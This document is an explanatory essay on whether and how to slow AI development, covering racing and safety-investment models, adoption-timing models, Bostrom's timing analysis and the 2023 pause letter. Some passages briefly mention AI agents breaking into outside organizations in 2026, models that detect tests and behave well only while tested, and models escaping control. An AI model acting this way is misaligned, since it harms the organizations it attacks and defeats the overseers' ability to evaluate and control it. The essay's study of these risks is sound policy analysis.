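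Companies sometimes delay a model's release for safety. The Next Web (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra in 2026 because the model could carry out cyberattacks. But a later release does not protect against what a model does inside the company. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) warned that staff could misuse an unreleased model, someone could steal it, or the model itself could cause harm. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests just before release could not have caught the problem behind the break-in at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants outside testers to work inside the companies with the same access as employees. OpenAI now requires an alignment evaluation before its staff can use models like Astra.

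Delaying only the public release could increase some risks. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 essay, points out that Anthropic had been using Claude Mythos internally for four months without releasing it publicly. The essay argues that keeping the most capable models inside companies gives the public and outside researchers less chance to understand them and react, while the companies can use them to build even stronger ones. It concedes that a delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, and that a public release would help competitors with their own AI research. It tentatively recommends delaying public release only if development and internal use slow down too.

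A waiting period before internal use would affect development more directly, but perhaps only slightly. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the effect with a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. If companies waited 60 days before using each new model for AI research, superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would arrive 126 days later. A 14-day wait, which Anthropic has adopted alongside its delayed training run, would delay it by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

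Gould and Bostock consider a delay of about four months too little, because Amodei hopes that pacing will gain a year or two. The same estimate is encouraging for people who mainly want better testing. If the forecast is right, testers could have 60 days with every new model, about twice the EU's 20 business days, for a total delay of about four months.

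## If responsibility pays, why do companies underinvest in it?

Testing costs money and delays products, so a company that wants the highest profit tests only as long as it expects further testing to bring in more than it costs. Some safeguards mostly benefit people who never pay the company, so it can profit from ethics work and still do far less of it than would be best for everyone. Competition can widen or narrow this gap, depending on what companies compete for.

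### The best amount for the company and for everyone

An invented company chooses its safety effort, s, between 0 (none) and 1 (everything that would help). Its yearly profit, in millions of dollars, is

100 + 40s − 50s².

The term 40s is the money that safety brings in, for instance from customers who trust the product. The term 50s² is the cost of safety, which rises faster and faster because the company does the cheapest work first. People outside the company gain 60s, which economists call an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one who decides.

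| Safety effort | Company's profit | Gain to outsiders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.4 | 108 | 24 | 132 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 48 | 148 |
| 1 | 90 | 60 | 150 |

At effort level s, more effort brings in money at a rate of 40 and costs money at a rate of 100 × s, so the company's profit peaks at s = 0.4. When outsiders are included, the benefit rises at a rate of 100, so the total net benefit peaks at s = 1.

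This company earns 100 with no safety effort (s = 0), 108 with some (s = 0.4) and 90 with the full amount (s = 1). A researcher who compared companies at 0.4 with companies at 0 would find that the responsible ones earn more, and might wrongly conclude that the market will produce enough safety on its own. If the company had to pay outsiders 60 × (1 − s) for the harm it leaves, its profit would also peak at s = 1. In practice, as Bengio and colleagues observe, companies have less reason to prevent harms that are spread over many people, appear late or are hard to trace.

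### When competition makes products safer

Competition can push companies to do more safety work. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market where one developer supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies with customer service chatbots. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice about canceling a booking, the agency can suffer a damaged reputation or a fine. The developer and the agencies can both reduce such errors by training the model on more safety data. With n examples, the cost of errors is proportional to 1/n^β. If β is 0.5, four times as much data halves the cost.

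In this model, the agencies generally invest more in safety than would maximize their industry's total profit. An agency that makes fewer errors has lower costs and takes business from its rivals, and it ignores their losses when deciding how much to invest. The developer may invest too little, because its training helps every agency but it collects only part of the benefit in fees. For example, extra training might cost the developer $6 million and save the agencies $10 million. If the developer can negotiate fees worth only half of that saving, it would recover only $5 million, so it skips the training.

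Tsoy's result depends on the agencies bearing the consequences of their own errors. He leaves out catastrophic risks, and he assumes that more safety data never makes the language model less useful. The result therefore applies best to user-facing quality.

### A race in which safety costs speed

Companies that compete to be first have a reason to cut safety work. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) presents a simple model in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The higher μ is, the less a team gains by lowering its safety level.

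The teams also have a level of enmity, e. At e = 0, a team doesn't mind if a rival succeeds first. At e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e to it. But with n teams it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

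s × e / μ = 1 / n, so s = μ / (e × n).

The chance of disaster is 1 − μ / (e × n), or zero if μ is at least e × n. The table uses Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with μ = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Disaster if no team knows any capability | Disaster if all capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

Two hostile teams that know nothing about their capabilities both settle at a safety level of 0.5. Each wins half the time, as it would if both took full precautions, so neither gains from the extra risk. But if only one of them took full precautions, it would win just one race in eight.

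Public information makes the race more dangerous because the leading team can see how much safety it has to give up. It lowers its safety until the second team no longer gains by undercutting it. At that point, the leader's safety level equals the size of its lead divided by e, so a team with a narrow lead keeps very little safety.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that safety slows a team down. When ethics work also improves the product, as it did for the face analysis programs, cutting it would not help a team win.

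### Why helping a competitor can backfire

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let the strength of that trade-off vary. In their model, developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning is its share of everyone's total performance. Its odds of avoiding a disaster are

A × (computing for safety)^α / (performance)^θ,

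where A is how productive its safety work is and α is how quickly safety improves with more computing. A high θ means that powerful systems are much harder to make safe. If θ is zero or negative, better performance doesn't make safety harder. Self-driving cars might be an example, since few people would buy a car that performed well but was unsafe.

The value of θ determines whether cheaper computing makes a disaster less likely. Suppose a developer's odds of avoiding one are 4 to 1, or 80 percent, and it then buys four times as much computing for both safety and performance. Each output grows with the square root of computing, so both double. If θ is 0, the odds of avoiding a disaster also double to 8 to 1, or 89 percent. If θ is 2, they fall to 2 to 1, or 67 percent, even though the developer uses four times as much computing for safety.

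When θ is high, subsidizing a weaker developer so it can catch up makes a disaster more likely, because a close race pushes developers to put performance first. Subsidizing the stronger developer does less damage because its larger lead lets it spend more on safety, but if θ is high enough, the safest choice is no subsidy. When θ is low, subsidizing the weaker developer is better because it no longer has to cut corners to stay in the race. A very large subsidy to a single developer can make a disaster extremely unlikely, since nobody else can compete.

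Using a model of competing developers, Jensen and colleagues found that subsidizing a developer that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals often reduces safety, partly because the rivals may cut corners to keep up. They solved the model for many sets of values, which shows a pattern but doesn't prove that it always holds.

Jensen and colleagues also describe a later model, by Emery-Xu and others, whose results on information differ from those of Armstrong's model. In the later model, making capabilities public reduces risk unless rivalry is intense and cutting corners almost guarantees victory.

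### Would a greater danger restrain the racers?

David Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even a very large danger of catastrophe would not restrain racing companies, although they would suffer in the catastrophe too. In a simplified version of his argument, being first is worth 10, and a catastrophe that harms everyone by an amount D happens with probability p whichever company is first. Going first is then worth 10 − pD and going second is worth −pD, so going first is better by 10 however large D is.

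Tan proposes two remedies. Liability would make the company that deploys an unsafe system bear more of the cost, and sharing the prize would make coming second less of a loss.

The danger cancels out only if the rival will go ahead anyway. If both companies could avoid the catastrophe by waiting, D would affect their choice. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a model in which two companies can keep racing forever when the risk is low, but not when it is high. Restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide their capabilities, as they can when they use their best models only internally.

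### Gan's model of three racing companies

Gan models a race between three companies, from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company devotes 5 percent of its computing power to safety research and chooses how to split the rest between capability research and customers. A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three. If there is none, they compete for a commercial prize. A company that arrives a year ahead of two equal rivals wins it 55 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are level.

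The model measures risk as a hazard, the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Gan asks how much one more month of delay must reduce the total hazard, added up over the period, before a company will accept it. If a common rule slowed all three companies together, a reduction of 0.25 percentage points would be enough to make up for earning the money a month later. A racing company requires

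3 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25 points,

or 33 times as much. The 3 is there because a company counts only a third of the hazard that its own research adds, since the other two thirds fall on its rivals. The second term is what it loses in the contest. Each month of delay costs it about 7.5 percent of its odds against each of two rivals, and the prize is half of all the value at stake.

| Scenario | Computing spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
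|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but each must spend 25% on safety | 75% | 16 months | 53.6% |
| One company slows to 0.06% by itself | 35% at its rivals | 20 months for its rivals | 57% |
| A common rule that allows up to 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| A common rule with no time limit | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

(The lengths in the second and third rows follow from Gan's formula.)

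When one company slows down, risk falls only 27 percent as much as it would under a common rule, because its rivals slow down only partly. A voluntary promise by all three companies to keep to the slow pace would fail, because each would gain by speeding up again.

In the model, requiring more safety work also makes companies race harder, which offsets part of the benefit. With a 25 percent safety requirement alone, the chance of catastrophe is 53.6 percent. Adding a common rule on speed lowers it to 4.1 percent. The model probably exaggerates how much companies would speed up, because it ignores revenue during the period. A company that spends 25 percent of its computing on safety and 75 percent on research has none left for customers.

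The same reasoning explains why the White House Accord does not slow the race in Gan's model. Its audits could lower the risk by increasing safety work, but a company would gain as much as before from going faster. If the audits made safety research more productive, the companies would speed up, which would cancel roughly 26 to 34 percent of the benefit.

Both incentives to race matter. If arriving early did not help a company win the prize, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 12 percent. If companies still competed for the prize but each counted all the hazard from its own research, the chance would fall to 33 percent. These two changes roughly match Tan's proposals for sharing the prize and for liability. If every company instead published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, though, companies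 would keep some findings private and foreign rivals could use the rest.

These figures describe a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months, the 75 percent and the number of companies from an example by the AI Futures Project, whose forecasters chose them by judgment. He also assumed that racing companies spend half their computing on research, and set the strength of the contest to produce that result. The speed of the race is therefore an input to the model, and the model adds the comparison with other scenarios.

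The benefit of a common rule depends on the starting risk. If racing carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, a common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, but his model cannot reproduce the assumed race when the risk is below about 12 percent. The benefit also depends on his assumption that safety knowledge keeps growing over time.

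### The race to the top

Amodei accepts that commercial competition can drive a race to the bottom, but he thinks a responsible company can also lead its rivals to act more responsibly. At his request, the recruits mentioned in the first section told other companies why they had chosen Anthropic, and he writes that this works "almost without fail". He also expects rivals to adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes.

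In the invented example at the start of this section, if skilled staff prefer careful companies, that might add 20s to profit. The most profitable safety effort would then rise from 0.4 to 0.6, still well below the best level for everyone, and only for practices that recruits notice and care about. Gan's model does not include recruiting, so its results on one company's restraint do not refute Amodei.

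The best evidence for a race to the top is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks, which the company published in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) notes in its own assessment, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: Version 3.0*, that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. California, New York and the EU later began requiring such frameworks. The timing fits Amodei's account, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind may have had other reasons to write theirs.

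The same assessment describes where the approach fell short. Anthropic could implement its current safeguards by itself, but it warned that stricter ones for more capable models might be impossible without collective action. In the new version of its policy, Anthropic also dropped its commitment to pause capability work on its own under certain conditions. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI welcomes the risk reports that the new policy requires and hopes other companies will copy them, but worries that those companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

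In October 2026 Amodei listed nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic money and made AI safer. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), one was to withhold its Mythos models from general release from February to June, which Amodei said probably gave up a significant part of a lead of several months. Another was to keep strict safeguards against biological weapons. Amodei said that rivals sometimes use the strictness of these safeguards to win customers from Anthropic. These decisions are evidence that Anthropic accepts some costs, but not that its rivals do the same, and competition seems to discourage safeguards like these that protect third parties.

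Amodei was answering Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had listed nine actions that he thought conflicted with Anthropic's mission. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the list included computing deals worth $500 billion and heavy spending on accelerating AI research. Amodei replied that these were ordinary business and predated his call for pacing. He conceded that Anthropic could have handled some other items better, including a comment that "you can't do safety from second place".

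### What would test it?

If there is a strong race to the top, rivals should adopt a practice soon after Anthropic does, even when it is expensive and mainly protects outsiders. They should also adopt practices that recruits mention faster than similar practices that recruits don't mention. Anthropic could test this by choosing several practices, selecting half of them at random, and asking new recruits to mention only those. The result would be rough because there are so few rivals, but it would be better evidence than the recollections of a chief executive who is defending his own strategy.

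A test like this would also help with the objection in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that candidates who want a job at Anthropic may praise a practice to show that they fit in, which would give rivals a false impression of how much it matters. Rivals might adopt the practice and then drop it once they found it did not attract staff, so the test would have to follow them long enough to see whether they kept it.

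The cases so far are hard to interpret. Anthropic and OpenAI each delayed a model in 2026 because it could carry out cyberattacks. One company may have influenced the other, or both may have reacted to the same danger. Anthropic also promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Amodei observes that the Accord later recommended similar steps for the whole industry. But by then the companies also had to satisfy a government. A clearer sign of influence would be what OpenAI and Google DeepMind do with their own frameworks now that Anthropic has loosened its policy.

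Even if rivals copy Anthropic's safeguards, they may also copy its speed. Amodei acknowledges that the race to the top works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead also accelerates the field. Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic until the summer of 2026, thinks the acceleration has been significant. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), he credits the company with important precedents and real sacrifices, but argues that it pressured OpenAI and Google to concentrate on self-improving AI and that its distrust of competitors has hampered cooperation. This distrust resembles the enmity in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, where more enmity means less safety.

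Nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without Anthropic. But researchers could check whether rivals launched their own models sooner than planned or moved computing power into capability research after Anthropic released a strong model, and compare those changes with the safeguards rivals adopted from Anthropic.

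## When does slower development reduce harm?

A rule that slowed every company would end the race described in the previous section, but it would reduce harm only if, in the extra time, people discovered a danger early enough to avoid it or researchers found a way to reduce it. Otherwise, the delay would postpone the benefits along with the harm, and it could even make a catastrophe more likely.

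### Waiting to learn about a danger

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models how quickly society should adopt a technology that raises growth but may have a hidden danger. Every industry starts with an old technology and can switch to the new one. If the danger exists, it surfaces at some unknown time and damages the industries that have switched, some of which cannot switch back. Schools, for example, might be unable to give up language models even after learning that the models harm students. Slowing here means later release, because the technology keeps improving while industries wait to use it.

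An industry should switch when

yearly gain > p × a × s × L.

Here p is the chance that the danger exists, a is the chance per year that it surfaces if it exists, s is the chance that the industry cannot switch back, and L is the loss if it can't. If every industry could switch back immediately, s would be zero and nobody would have a reason to wait.

Waiting helps because each year without a disaster makes it less likely that the technology is dangerous. Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20 percent chance of a danger that would take an average of 20 years to surface. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance falls to about 8 percent, and after 40 years to about 3 percent. Industries where the technology could do little damage should therefore switch first, and the rest should follow faster and faster as the probability of danger falls.

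In their example, the old technology grows by 2 percent a year and the new one by 2.6 percent. If disaster strikes, half the industries that have switched cannot switch back, and the damage is one to five times their output. On the best path, the new technology takes about 40 years to reach every industry. If it grows by 3.8 percent, it takes almost 60, because a more powerful technology also does more damage. These numbers are illustrations rather than forecasts. The 20 percent risk of disaster, for instance, is double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts.

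Companies in this model switch too early because they bear only part of the damage. One remedy is to keep the technology out of the most dangerous industries for a time and let the others choose freely. That would slow only some uses of AI.

### When only use reveals the harm

Acemoglu and Lensman assume, mostly for simplicity, that people learn about the danger as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning from use. (Gans is a different economist from Gan, whose model of racing companies appeared in the previous section.)

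A hypothetical example shows how much depends on this assumption. A product benefits its users by 10 a year for two years, but there is a 30 percent chance that it also does hidden harm of 30 a year. A year of use by everyone would reveal the harm, and in some cases a year of testing would too. The table gives the average benefit minus harm over both years.

| How people can learn about the harm | Can users give the product up? | Everyone starts now | Nobody starts until year two |
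|---|---|---|---|
| Only from use | Yes | 8 | 1 |
| Only from use | No | 2 | 1 |
| Also from testing | Yes | 8 | 7 |
| Also from testing | No | 2 | 7 |

If everyone starts now, the first year is worth 10 − 0.3 × 30 = 1. In the second year, users who can give up the product keep it only if it is harmless, so that year is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. If they can't give it up, they also face a 30 percent chance of losing 20, which lowers the two-year total from 8 to 2.

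Waiting is better only in the last row, where testing works and users cannot go back. Acemoglu and Lensman assume both, and changing either assumption reverses the result. In the second row, a limited release does best. If the chance of noticing the harm equals the share of people who use the product, starting with about 58 percent of people is worth 3.

When people learn only from use and can reverse it, using a product may be worthwhile even if they expect it to do more harm than good in the first year. Gans's condition is that the chance of harm must be below

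(1 + δ) × b / (d + δ × b),

where b is the yearly benefit, d is the yearly harm, and δ is how much the second year counts compared with the first. (His draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but his own equations lead to a plus.) In the example, with both years counting equally, the limit is 50 percent. Without learning it would be 33 percent.

### A biased lending model and a loss of control

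Before releasing a new lending model, a bank can test it on old applications and compare the results for different groups. But old records do not show whether the applicants the bank rejected would have repaid, so some errors may appear only when the bank lends to similar people. The bank can also withdraw the model quickly, so a short period of testing followed by a limited release suits this case better than years of waiting.

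However, Gans's argument works only if somebody looks for the harm. A rejected applicant cannot do this alone, and the bank may have little reason to. The bank can reverse its decision by withdrawing the model, but this doesn't give a family the house it failed to buy. The harm to rejected applicants is therefore only partly reversible, which strengthens the case for testing the model before using it.

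Losing control of a very advanced system would be irreversible for everyone, so nobody could use the experience to make a better decision next time. That makes wide use a poor way to learn about this danger. If tests could reveal it, waiting would be right, as in the last row of the table. The decision is harder if tests are unreliable, for instance because a model detects them and behaves well while being tested. In that case, people learn little by waiting unless they also improve the tests.

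Developers can learn from weaker systems, whose failures do limited damage. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents in 2026 revealed faults that the companies could work on. But these lessons protect people only if stronger systems fail in similar ways.

### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that decides how far to scale up a technology and cannot scale it down again. The model allows for learning both from use and from waiting. The company takes more risk than society would like because it gets a large share of the gains or escapes part of the harm. It may also know more about the danger than the regulator does.

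Their solution is an adaptive speed limit. In each period, the regulator works out how far it would scale up the technology itself, given what it knows, and forbids the company to go further. It sets a new limit when new evidence arrives. For example, it might let a company double the computing power of its largest model this year, and allow another doubling next year only if the results are reassuring. This is pacing, but it becomes a halt if the evidence is bad enough.

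The company may always go slower than the limit. Since it likes risk more than society does, it will do so only when it has good reason to, and its caution also benefits society. On average, the outcome is at least as good as if the regulator had controlled the technology alone, whatever the company knows. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy offers a better guarantee. They also show that, among the policies with this guarantee, the speed limit is the only one the regulator will never have a reason to abandon later.

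The guarantee holds even when the regulator lacks information about the company, but it does not protect anyone if the regulator misjudges the danger and sets the limit too high. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

They also consider the 2023 open letter's call for a halt premature in hindsight because, they argue, more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. They made this argument in June 2026, a month before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the break-ins.

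### Danger per month and danger per step

To make a technology safer, researchers have to find ways to control it as well as learn that it is dangerous. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) calculates how long finding those controls might take. He leaves competition out of this companion to his racing model and examines what would happen if companies followed a given rule.

Gan separates two sources of danger. State hazard comes from operating a model, and it adds up month by month, because each month gives the model more chances to escape control. Step hazard comes from advancing to a stronger model whose behavior nobody knows yet. It depends on how far capability advances, not on how long the advance takes. Safety knowledge, S, reduces both:

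hazard per month = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of advance) × e^(−S).

Each increase of 0.69 in S halves the hazard.

Slower development means operating dangerous models for more months while taking the same number of steps up in capability. Suppose operating the models adds 1 point of hazard a month, and the advance to the strongest model adds 10 points in total, however long it takes. The total hazard is then 20 points if development takes 10 months and 30 points if it takes 20. The slower path is safer only if the extra research it allows cuts its total hazard by more than a third.

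### Can safety research finish in time?

Gan applies this to the scenario from his racing model (18 months at full speed, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe). A regulator wants to promise to keep the three leading companies' combined hazard below about 4.9 percent a month. It also wants to promise to delay no advance by more than 12 months, because a foreign rival would need about a year to catch up.

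Without any safety knowledge, the strongest model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month. (A hazard is a rate, so it can exceed 1. At 2.82, the chance of a catastrophe within a month is 94 percent.) That is 57 times the limit, so research has to cut it in half about 5.8 times. With all computing power devoted to safety research, each halving takes about 2.9 months. Using Gan's unrounded figures,

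5.84 halvings × 2.94 months = 17.2 months.

The regulator has 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12-month delay. If safety research is half as productive as Gan assumes, it needs 34 months, and the regulator cannot keep both promises under any rule. Keeping both is impossible whenever productivity is below 57 percent (17.2 / 30) of the assumed level.

Raising safety's share of computing power from the usual 5 percent to 100 percent makes safety knowledge grow only 2.7 times as fast, because some learning needs no dedicated computing and the rest has diminishing returns to it.

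The 17.2 months also leave no computing for developing the stronger models, so Gan describes a plan that includes both development and safety research. Companies stop advancing capability for a year and put all their computing into safety research while the supply of computing power quadruples. They can then follow their original development path with an eighth of their computing instead of half, and use the rest for safety.

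This plan fulfills both promises if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. At that level, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. But customers get no service for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years. If the regulator could rule out productivity below the assumed level, a halt of 7.5 months would be enough, and customers would lose 4.1 percent.

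The assumed productivity of safety research is the weakest part of the calculation, because nobody has measured how much a month of research reduces the risk of catastrophe. Gan's figure, 8.3 percent a month at normal spending, comes from a judgment by the AI Futures Project that strict regulation would lower the risk from 75 to 40 percent. Amodei argues that current models make safety research far more productive than it was, but his argument does not include a number that a regulator could use.

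### How slowing can increase the risk

A regulator could instead tell companies how to divide their computing power. Such a rule has predictable effects on development dates, but its effect on safety depends on how much the safety research achieves. In one version, companies may use only 7.7 percent of their computing power for capability research and must use 25 percent for safety research. Development then takes 30 months instead of 18. If the safety research achieves nothing, the chance of catastrophe rises by 5.4 percentage points, because companies operate dangerous models for longer.

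Another rule would require companies to use 21-month-old models for their AI research. If safety research achieves nothing, the rule would raise the chance of catastrophe by 16.8 percentage points. Most of the extra time comes late, when the models are most dangerous.

A limit on hazard has the opposite weakness, because it keeps the danger constant but lengthens the delay when research is less productive. Gan's limit requires a delay of 25 months if research is half as productive as assumed, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive.

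A 12-month halt at the start would lower the risk by 4.7 points even if researchers learned nothing. The first model is fairly safe to operate, and computing power keeps growing during the halt, so companies later pass through the most dangerous stages faster. But Gan assumes that rushing through a stage does not make the step itself more dangerous. If it does, the halt could increase the risk.

### When is the best time to stop?

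Under Gan's usual assumptions, an early halt is best. Knowledge gained at the start protects every later model, and three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months of full-speed development. By then, the current model is so dangerous to operate that halting development while still using it can do more harm than the research prevents.

A later halt can be better if researchers learn more from advanced models and some of what they learned from early ones stops being useful. The table shows a 12-month halt under four sets of assumptions. During the halt, companies move the computing power they used for capability research to safety research.

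| Productivity of safety research at the end, compared with the start | Early safety knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start | Fall in chance of catastrophe if the halt starts at once | Fall if it starts in the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Same | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
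| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

The starting date matters less here than whether early knowledge lasts. Even in the last row, stopping immediately achieves most of the possible benefit. A company unsure when the most dangerous stage will arrive therefore loses little by stopping too early but could lose a lot by stopping too late.

### Counting the people who die during a delay

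Gan counts catastrophes and lost services, but not deaths that advanced AI might have prevented. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes those deaths central in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), pointing out that about 170,000 people die every day. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal illness.

He supposes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. A superintelligence that worked as intended would cure aging and raise this to 1,400 years. If the only choice is to launch it now or never, and p is the chance that it kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

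(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any p below 97 percent. The result depends heavily on the size of the prize. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

People can also wait while safety research reduces the risk. Bostrom calculates how long they should wait if their only aim is to live as long as possible on average:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk now: 5% | Risk now: 20% | Risk now: 50% | Risk now: 80% |
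|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The reductions in risk are relative, so a 20 percent risk that falls by 10 percent is 18 percent a year later, a gain of 2 percentage points. But in Bostrom's model, 2.5 percent of people die during that year, and four in five of them would have survived a launch. Those avoidable deaths, 2 percent of the population, almost cancel the gain in safety, so the best wait is short.

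But the model overstates the harm of short delays. With about 8 billion people alive, 170,000 deaths a day is a little under 0.8 percent a year, while the model uses 2.5 percent. Bostrom gets the higher figure by spreading deaths evenly, as if a child were as likely to die this year as a 90-year-old. With the actual death rate, the first year of waiting in the example would lose about 0.6 points and still gain 2, so the best delay would be several years instead of eight months. The error matters less for long delays, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age.

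### Bostrom's case for a late pause

Bostrom also considers what happens if safety research speeds up once companies have the system they plan to release, because researchers could then study it and use it to help with their work. In one scenario, such a system is five years away and the risk today is 50 percent. The best plan is to pause for 1.3 years once the system exists. If people could also choose when to build it, the best plan would be to build it at once and then pause for the same 1.3 years.

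Gan's results favor an early halt under most of his assumptions. He and Bostrom disagree partly because they make different assumptions about what happens during a pause. In the main version of Bostrom's model, people keep dying of ordinary causes, but the new system does no harm until its release. In Gan's model, companies are already operating the system during the pause, and the danger is high. Bostrom acknowledges that advanced systems could make the world more dangerous during a pause, and says this would be a reason to keep the pause short.

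He also lists ways a pause could backfire. If it comes too early and nothing happens, people may refuse a later pause when they need it more. A pause with an exception for national security could move AI development into the military, and a national pause could move development to less careful countries. For these and other reasons, he says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

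### Objections to counting only people now alive

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom's calculation leaves out future generations. Bostrom states this limit openly, but Häggström thinks he should still take responsibility for publishing this part of the analysis first, since policymakers could use it to justify an AI race.

Häggström also argues that people alive now care about more than living longer. Many want humanity to continue after them, and few would accept a large risk to everyone for a chance to live a thousand years. Bostrom thinks people's concern for their families roughly cancels out, because young people who could wait also want their parents to live. But his argument covers only relatives who are alive now.

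Consent is a separate problem. Unlike a patient, who can refuse surgery, nobody could opt out of a superintelligence that might kill everyone. Häggström would require a solid majority of the world's population to agree, and he criticizes Bostrom for not mentioning consent. People's interests also differ, since a healthy 20-year-old has more to lose from an early launch than someone who is old or sick. Bostrom notes that old and sick people have less time to wait, so giving extra weight to the worst off generally favors launching earlier.

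In a forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that he considers this perspective part of a more plausible view and does not endorse it as a complete one. He argued that governments already give much more weight to their present citizens than to people who might live in the distant future. A critic answered that giving future people less weight is very different from being indifferent to human extinction.

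Other readers objected that superintelligence is not the only possible way to extend life. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer wait. In his scenario with a 50 percent risk, the best pause grows from 1.3 to 6.3 years if death rates fall to the same low level without superintelligence.

Including future generations would change the result much more. At today's death rate, a year's delay would lead to about 62 million deaths that could have been avoided, if superintelligence could have saved all those people. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save a similar number of people now alive, 80 million on average. If another 100 billion people would be born in the future, the same reduction would also save a billion future lives on average. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that, if future people count, even a very long delay could be worthwhile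 if it made extinction less likely.

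## Who wants AI development slowed, who does not, and what has been tried?

Companies, governments and researchers disagree about whether to slow AI development, how to slow it, and who should decide, but the models in the previous section assume that somebody can set the pace.

### The 2023 letter and a reply to it

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, published the open letter mentioned in the first section. Its signers asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, arguing that laboratories were racing to build systems nobody could reliably control. They wanted laboratories and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety rules, and governments to impose it if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed, but no leading laboratory stopped. Elon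 Musk, one of the signers, announced his AI company, xAI, that July.

Timnit Gebru, who had worked on the Gender Shades audit, replied within days together with Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. They objected that the letter focused on imagined future systems while companies were already exploiting workers, taking people's data and spreading synthetic text and images. They wanted laws that make companies disclose their training data, label synthetic content and take responsibility for what their products do.

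They had found a gap in the proposal, because a halt in training leaves existing systems in use. A hospital with a biased algorithm could have kept using it for the whole six months. A law that held the hospital or its supplier responsible would protect patients whether or not anyone was training a larger model.

But accountability mostly works after someone has been harmed, so it offers little protection against irreversible harm. A government could pursue both aims, and the events of 2026 have brought them closer. After AI agents broke into outside organizations, people worried about loss of control asked for audits, incident disclosure and legal liability, much as Gebru and her coauthors had for everyday harms.

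### Brusseau's acceleration ethics

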